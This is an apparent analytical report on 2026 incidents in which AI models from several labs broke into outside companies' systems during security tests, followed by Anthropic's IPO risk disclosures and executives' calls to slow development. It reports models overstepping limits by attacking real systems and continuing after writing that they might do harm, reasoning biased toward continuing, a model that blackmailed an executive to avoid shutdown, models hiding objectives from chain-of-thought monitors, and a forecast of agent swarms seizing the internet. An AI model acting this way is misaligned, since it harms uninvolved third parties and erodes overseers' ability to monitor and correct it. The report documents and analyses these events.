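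Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of what it called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, since the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for part of the exercise. It also listed differences from OpenAI's case, for example that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped by itself. The company wrote that this gave it "cautious optimism".

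Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when the only evidence was what Claude had written. It had since rerun the models from various points in the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made the internet look more obviously real, Mythos 5 wrote that it might do harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now described the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

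The newest model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring. When Anthropic reran that incident, the model kept attacking in most runs, and the company suggested that the first result may have been luck. In its July report, Anthropic had warned that three cases were too few to be sure, but it had still used this one to support its optimism, and readers could have taken it as a sign that newer models behave better.

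In the same assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's first review had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic found the missed records while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

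This second account is more believable because it made Anthropic's models look worse. The company also knew that METR would see the records, which made it risky to repeat a flattering claim. Anthropic did have a reason to stress the danger, since it wants the industry to agree on a slower pace of development. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Dario Amodei later cited the Hugging Face attack to support that aim. But a company that only wanted to alarm people about AI could have focused on OpenAI's agents instead of its own.

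### Meta and Google

Meta and Google said much less. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. Mann had already reported the break-in in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing a source who said the model had also made changes inside those systems. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The reporter in Huo (2026), *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls the statement "very brief and vague". Meta did not name the victim or describe the damage.

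Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that it did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action" (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta had just launched a coding agent to compete with Codex and Claude Code. It promised "a full retrospective" once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026).

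Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly available login details in the other two. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Irregular had told the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), so Google had probably known for at least seven weeks.

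Google did not announce the break-ins. It said it had no need to, because Gemini had stopped by itself in each case and its safety checks had therefore worked. It had made sure that the three companies knew and had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. If the companies suffered no harm and Irregular had fixed the fault, a public announcement might have done them little good.

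Gemini got into other companies' systems before it stopped. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that the model believed the sites were part of the test. Anthropic had retracted a very similar claim nine days earlier. Google may have better evidence for its claim, but it published no test of whether Gemini would stop again.

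| Incident | Date of event | Date disclosed | Who disclosed first | Cause the company named | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and a slow response | Stronger isolation, and monitoring of reasoning in tests of its most capable models |
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic | Misconfiguration; later, biased and reckless models as well | Automatic blocking during tests, and clear instructions about permitted targets |
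| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | 9 September | Anthropic | The same misconfiguration, with the model's behaviour still under study | A much wider search of its records, and an investigation by METR |
| Meta | Not given | 5 August | The Information | Misconfiguration by Irregular | None announced with the statement |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | Wall Street Journal | Testing error; Google denied that the model was misaligned | Irregular changed its testing process |

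### What "misconfiguration" leaves out

A misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there. A person taking a hacking exam who notices that the target is a real business can stop. Anthropic wrote in July that the lengths Mythos 5 went to would have shown a human participant that this was no longer an exercise.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the actions did not result from a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of that month, named the models' behaviour as a cause alongside the poor security of the company's tests.

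The security fault still mattered. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, and it is very likely right. As with the deleted database at PocketOS, several things had to go wrong, and each company could choose which of them to mention. A wrong setting is the most convenient one to mention, because a company can fix it quickly and it casts no doubt on the product. It is much harder to explain to potential customers why a model attacked strangers to pass a test.

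Meta's statement blamed the error on Irregular alone, though Meta had hired Irregular and supplied the model. Anthropic also named Irregular, but it listed checks that both companies had failed to make and promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It then told every outside tester of its unreleased models to verify that a test is sealed before starting, and to tell the model what it must not do. Its earlier prompts had said only that the internet was unavailable, which gave the model no guidance when it did have access.

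Meta also described its incident as similar to those at "other companies". The comparison was accurate for Anthropic's incident, but OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that OpenAI had tried to isolate, and hundreds of them had worked together. Someone who read only Meta's statement could not tell how much these cases differed, so the comparison could make an incident seem more or less serious than it was.

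OpenAI could not blame a partner for its test. By August it had said that the attack "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The warning is fair, but it also makes OpenAI's failure sound useful to everyone else.

### Whether a test on real systems is deployment

Osmonbekov pointed out that all these incidents took place in internal evaluations, not in products that customers were using. The tests did not begin as deployment, because the developers meant the agents to attack imitation targets, and nobody told an agent to attack Hugging Face.

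The companies had switched off many of their products' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to a similar test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the company's first three incidents. A shop that uses one of these models to answer e-mail therefore does not necessarily face the same danger as a company running hacking tests.

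The distinction made no difference to the victims, however. The people whose records were in the database that Opus 4.7 entered had not agreed to the risk, and neither had the strangers whose e-mail a hijacked browser agent reads. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, classes the Meta case as harm to property and disruption of another company's operations, even though it happened in a test.

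No one can be sure that the behaviour will stay inside laboratories. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested imagining the same agents as personal assistants that share e-mail, chat and documents. Those channels would let them pass instructions to one another, which is what a computer worm needs to spread. OpenAI's safeguards might well stop the agents from doing this, but they would have to keep working across millions of users.

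The prototype label matters most for deciding when a model has to meet strict safety requirements. OpenAI reassured the public that the prototype behind most of the attack had never been meant for release. The released GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity, according to Greenblatt. If a company saves its strictest checks for release, a model like the prototype never has to pass them. It makes more sense to base the controls on what an agent could reach if the isolation failed. Anthropic came close to this view in July, when it wrote that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models.

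### What the companies gave up

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work. In its first statement, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and a week later it reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It then moved staff to security and safety and, for two weeks, paused part of the training of the newest models it intended to release. On 26 August OpenAI was slowly restarting some research under the new controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

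That run restarted two days later, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The release of the company's next model, Astra, had also been delayed, and began on 3 September. Both delays were short. OpenAI said it tightened its controls partly because of the attack and partly because of Astra's abilities. The company was also protecting itself, because the agents had taken control of part of its own systems. Any business would stop work to fix a security flaw like that, even if it didn't care about Hugging Face.

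Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. This was an unusual sacrifice because the tests are a safety measure. Stopping them protects third parties from the model but leaves the developer knowing less about what the model can do. The pause delays a release only if the company refuses to release an untested model. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better filter.

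In the same August post, Anthropic described larger steps it had taken before anyone knew about the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. In a security drive that began the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped most work on new features.

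These earlier steps are better evidence of concern than the summer pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to a scandal when it took them. They also show that a company can spend heavily on safety and still miss something. Anthropic admitted that the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and all four of its break-ins happened during such evaluations.

OpenAI paused work on its models again after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause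 to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The controls introduced in August had evidently not been enough, though this time OpenAI stopped the affected run itself, before an outside company had reported an attack.

At the end of the month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said it did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Customers might not have wanted such a model either, so OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve it. But it could have released the model with a warning, as it had done with ChatGPT agent the year before.

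## The risks Anthropic listed for investors in its 2026 prospectus

While Anthropic was investigating its models' break-ins, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. It published the prospectus on 26 October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages list risks.

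### What the law requires

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the material risks of investing in it. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts weigh both how likely a possible event is and how much damage it would do, so even a remote danger can be material. For example, a 1% chance of wiping out a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion.

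Buyers of new shares can sue over an omission under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can't recover more than the offer price, so Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion, could owe at most about that much. If its lawyers saw a one-in-a-million chance that leaving out a paragraph would cost the full amount, the expected loss would be $81,300, far more than the cost of writing the paragraph.

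The SEC asks companies to discuss risks concisely and discourages generic warnings, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. Companies also don't have to estimate how likely each risk is, so Anthropic says that it "could" lose key staff and that its technology "could" threaten humanity, without indicating which is more likely.

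Readers can learn more from statements about past events than from statements about possible ones. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had told them that its risks had not materially changed when it allegedly already knew that a software fault had exposed users' data. A company may therefore mislead investors if it describes a past event as a mere possibility, so it has a strong reason to say when something has already happened.

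### Agents that act before anyone can intervene

Anthropic told investors that its agents can work on complicated tasks for hours or days. During that time they could change code, "delete or modify data", break into other systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible", NDTV reported. The worry is realistic, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. Anthropic had also recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code for many customers, so fewer of an agent's actions needed a person's approval.

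Anthropic warned that agents might find ways around its safeguards. It also wrote that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In that statement, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards had failed at least once, but did not say how often.

The company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside systems, which it had already announced. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Even if this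 is true, a model can harm outsiders by persisting too far with its assigned task. In September, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 kept attacking after writing that it might do harm.

Anthropic disclosed further, smaller incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

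Anthropic also uses its own models as agents to write a growing share of its code and, increasingly, to carry out its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that misaligned behaviour in this work could damage the training of future models. If a model introduced a subtle fault into the test that Anthropic uses to check its successor, the successor might pass when it should fail, and then help write the next test. Anthropic wrote that such faults could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News.

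Anthropic conceded that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An earlier draft said more bluntly that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation" on Anthropic's ability to assess their safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An investor could also read this as a warning about the next system card, because a model that recognises a test can behave better in it than it does in ordinary use.

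### Whether the models had already tried blackmail

Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic admitted that its models had behaved like blackmailers or only warned that they might. Mills reported that AI models, including Anthropic's own, had already done so, and NDTV also described it as past behaviour. CBS News described it as a possibility, as did IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, which added that Anthropic was not alleging that Claude currently behaves this way. These reports quote the word "blackmail" without the accompanying verb, so their quotations don't show which account is correct.

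Some of the confusion may date from September, when Reuters described a draft of the prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* noted that the draft presented blackmail as a possibility even though incidents had already occurred. Anthropic may have changed the wording before October. It may also have covered past and future together, as it did when discussing its safeguards.

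Mills's version is more likely to be the one in the published filing, because it specifies whose models were involved and because the behaviour had occurred. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the e-mail system of a fictional company. The model read that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. According to Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?*, Anthropic reported deception or blackmail in up to 96% of relevant scenarios. Anthropic later said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models. It could therefore truthfully tell investors that its models had done this in tests and that it was not claiming the current Claude does it.

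### Who pays when an agent does harm

Anthropic told investors that blaming the user might not work as a defence. Amazon had blamed "user error" after the outage at AWS. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic warned that customers could bring claims even if they had configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves. The possible harms included bodily injury, damage to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances.

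One open question Anthropic listed is whether an agent's action legally binds the business that deployed it. Suppose a distributor connects an agent to its ordering system and accidentally sets the spending limit at $1 million instead of $10,000. The agent misreads a stock report and orders 10,000 pumps. The supplier wants to be paid, the distributor says it never agreed to the order, and the developer points to the distributor's spending limit. The supplier's claim may depend on whether the agent's order binds the distributor.

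Anthropic also said it was unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. If an agent that controls factory machinery injures a worker, the classification could decide the case, because people injured by a defective product often don't have to prove that its maker was careless, while people injured by a service usually do. It is also unclear whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which have broad protection in the United States from lawsuits over what their users post.

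Many readers first learned of these questions from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* (30 September), which drew on Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The Reuters report appeared almost four weeks before Anthropic published the prospectus, when only the confidential draft existed. Accounts of the October filing show that it still included the warning about liability.

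In the draft prospectus, Anthropic said that the caps on liability in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents. Even an enforceable cap usually binds only the customer who signed the contract. ABC News reported that, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on 18 July. Someone wrongly suspected because of such a tip would have no contract with Anthropic, so a cap agreed with a customer would be unlikely to limit their claim.

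Regulators also had not settled who would be liable for an agent's actions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for something nobody could foresee.

Anthropic warned that insurance might not cover a catastrophic AI incident, which could exceed the capacity or expertise of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." Insurers depend on losses that happen separately. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, and the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. But if every customer's agent runs on the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer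 may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. The average loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but far fewer insurers can survive the second.

### Safety work that may fall behind

Anthropic warned that its models might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It presented this partly as a business risk, since safety incidents could bring regulation or damage its reputation. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

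The obvious remedy is to slow down or spend more on safety. In the September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear and didn't say how much it spent on it. Earlier that month, it said that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety during one sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and the figure doesn't include computing for customers or the cost of staff.

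Slowing down would also be expensive. Mills put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of its agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue, though Anthropic expects to grow. It had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could probably afford a pause, but a longer pause would mean paying more for computers that earned it nothing.

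Anthropic disclosed one decision that had already hurt its business. It had refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The military then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The refusal is better evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes misuse than its warnings about what could happen, although it concerns what customers do with the models rather than agents that misbehave.

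### How the prospectus worded the danger to humanity

In the sentence that made most of the headlines, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" within the company and elsewhere that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if safeguards, oversight and security were inadequate. It said the danger was greatest if people misused such systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic did not say that it agreed with these concerns.

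thezvi complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misalignment mostly as a routine problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". The comparison with its leaders supports him. Nolan reported that Dario Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). An investor who read a 10% chance of extinction would probably react differently from one who read that concerns exist.

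Hubinger's estimate may also have made it harder for Anthropic to leave the risk out of its prospectus. Before the filing, The State of AI, a little-known site, argued that understating the danger might cause Anthropic more legal trouble than stating it, because a senior employee was publicly contradicting the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more precise than the prospectus. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can use these ratings to rank the dangers and later check whether Anthropic was wrong, although the ratings are not numerical probabilities. A reassuring report and a frightening risk factor can both be honest, because the report deals with particular models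 while the prospectus covers much more powerful ones that may come later.

### The founders' letter beside the risk section

Anthropic's founders also wrote a letter to prospective shareholders. They called the company "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". The letter and the other promotional parts of the prospectus deal with many of the same subjects as the warnings:

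| Subject | Case for investing | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's purpose | It exists partly to help the world avoid AI's dangers | Its own models could take harmful actions at scale |
| Safety as a business | The market will reward reliable, secure AI | The returns on safety work are unclear |
| Effect on the economy | AI will transform every sector and could greatly speed up growth | AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries |
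| Biology | AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach | Its best models could give meaningful help to people developing biological weapons |
| Staff | The company is driven by its values | Staff may lose trust in its leaders if they think it is not living up to those values |

The benefits and risks that Anthropic described are compatible. The founders admitted that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". But Anthropic described the benefits more confidently. It wrote that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", while it mostly used "could" for the harms. Some of this is the ordinary difference between a sales pitch and a legal warning. However, the benefits and dangers depend on the same capabilities, so anyone who is sure that those capabilities will arrive has some reason to be surer about the dangers.

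### Comparison with other companies' filings

| Filing | Risk section | Length of document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, published October 2026 | 93 pages, about 69,800 words | 335 pages |
| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 pages | 261 pages in the main body |
| SpaceX, 2026 | About 38 pages | 277 pages |
| Quantinuum | About 50,400 words | Not reported |
| Meta, at its listing | About 15,600 words | Not reported |

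Anthropic's risk section is about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but only about 40% longer than that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has much less reason to discuss threats to human survival. The length of a risk section is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a company's products are. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary subjects, such as competition, its dependence on a few large customers and local opposition to data centres.

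Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in an IPO filing. If that is right, SpaceX's filing earlier in 2026 did not go as far, even though SpaceX owns xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had told jurors that AI could kill everyone. Established software companies have described the risks of AI more narrowly. Microsoft's 2018 annual report, for example, warned that flawed algorithms or biased data could harm its reputation or make it liable. AI was a smaller part of what Microsoft's investors were buying, because the company had many other products to sell.

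Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The other filings have the same limit. Anthropic did mention surveillance states, weapons and concentrated power, but its filing tends to present even a catastrophe as something that could "adversely affect our business". The IBM developers, who weren't writing for the SEC, had thought about risk in much the same way.

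### Candour and legal protection

Mills called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that companies owe the public disclosure this clear when they ask for its money. The two explanations overlap, since a company that wants to protect itself from shareholders should tell them what it knows.

The filing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. The break-ins and the blackmail tests were already public, so leaving them out would have been dangerous, and repeating them gave investors little new information. The warnings also have some advertising value. Ortutay observes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, because the company presents itself as the responsible developer.

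Some of these admissions could still be used against Anthropic in court. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A warning that protects Anthropic from its shareholders could help someone else show that the company foresaw the danger. Similarly, a customer challenging a liability cap could quote Anthropic's own doubts about whether the cap is enforceable. Lawyers might have advised including these passages anyway, since a shareholder lawsuit could be larger, but Anthropic still had to accept one legal risk to reduce another.

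### How investors responded

Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83 because of strong demand, and sold 980 million shares on 18 November. The $81.3 billion it raised was a record, above the $75 billion that SpaceX had initially raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for members of the public.

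Trading began the next day at $111.50. The shares closed just above $97, 17% above the offer price, as American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the close. The investment bank Needham set a target of $150 (Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). However, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a Truist study of 32 of the largest offerings, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

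The high price doesn't show that investors thought the danger to humanity was small. Selling Anthropic and buying Walmart would not help an investor who believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, because both shares would be worthless if it did. The danger reduces the expected value of every share by the same 10%, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one company to another. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's shares and its bonds.

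A smaller accident, such as an agent destroying a customer's records, would hurt Anthropic much more than Walmart. Before the filing, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treated rogue AI as this kind of operational risk, one that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. Investors seem to have decided that Anthropic's prospects outweighed this risk. They may also have expected other people, or their insurers, to bear much of the cost.

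On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident of their safety. He wrote that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This goes further than thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but expected the rest of the industry to join any broader slowdown. The founders have the power to keep the promise because they jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes. Outside shareholders therefore can't outvote them, whether to speed Anthropic up or to slow it down.

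## Executives in public and employees in private, July to November 2026

Amodei's promise on the day of the listing repeated an argument he had been making since September, and by then OpenAI's leaders were making a similar one. Over the same months, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the companies were moving too fast, some under their own names and others anonymously to a reporter.

### Two essays in September

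On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting a model to do what people would consider right.

Pachocki was most specific about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought. It tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, because punishing a model for writing down a bad plan could teach it to hide the plan. OpenAI's tests showed that this monitoring was becoming less reliable. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

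He proposed turning companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until those bars existed, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he wrote that OpenAI would keep directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because he saw no other way to stay at the forefront.

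Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reached critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
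2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support because it was legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China, without giving up export controls on chips.

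Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, so endorsing them committed neither company to act alone.

### The swarm forecast

Amodei's most quoted claim was about agents like those that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be able to seize "the entire internet" by building a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Six to 12 months after the essay is March to September 2027.

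Amodei's forecast depends on agents becoming much more capable while staying about as badly aligned as the July swarm. Their abilities were growing, but Pachocki had just described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He still doubted that alignment would improve fast enough to keep up with capabilities. The forecast also depends on defenders failing to use the same technology to improve their own systems. Pachocki considered this defensive use the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly.

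Specialists disagreed about how seriously to take such warnings. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News, in *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), that existential risk received media attention out of proportion to its likelihood. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had helped investigate the July attack, was more worried. NPR quoted her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

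Amodei's warning will be hard to disprove, because he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of this. If September 2027 passes and it hasn't happened, he can say that agents had the ability but better safeguards stopped them. The warning would be easier to check if he had named a test that agents would pass by then.

### Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. By Rai's account, he warned that AI might advance too fast for people to monitor and that one company, person or country might use it to impose its interests on everyone else. He asked for international standards for assessing AI systems and for faster reporting of incidents. OpenAI had only recently started work on a formal policy for reporting its own serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that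 "right now we don't have one" and that OpenAI was not alone.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told a summit in Dublin in October that the year's break-ins were early warning shots. He said that agents could not yet cause the damage that might be possible within a few years, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027. He proposed security practices borrowed from the biological and nuclear sectors, and an international body to certify powerful systems. Google had not announced its own model's three break-ins until a newspaper reported them.

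ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied the proposed general slowdown was unnecessary, and that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If a company can hold back a risky model by itself, it may not need an agreement with its rivals. But a cautious company may lose customers and staff to a faster one, and its delay doesn't make the faster company's model safer.

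### A limit measured in perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki made his September proposal more specific. He suggested that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes the proposal in full.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage it has not seen before, the model gives a probability *p* to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. OpenAI tracks the average of −log *p*, called log-perplexity, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37% (e⁻⁰·⁹⁹).

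The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the scores at which OpenAI noticed new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
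| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

These small changes in the score came with large changes in what the models could do, and Pachocki wrote that nobody could have predicted the abilities from the scores. He therefore argues for stopping at an agreed score, since a developer that waits for a dangerous ability to show up in tests may not be testing for the right one.

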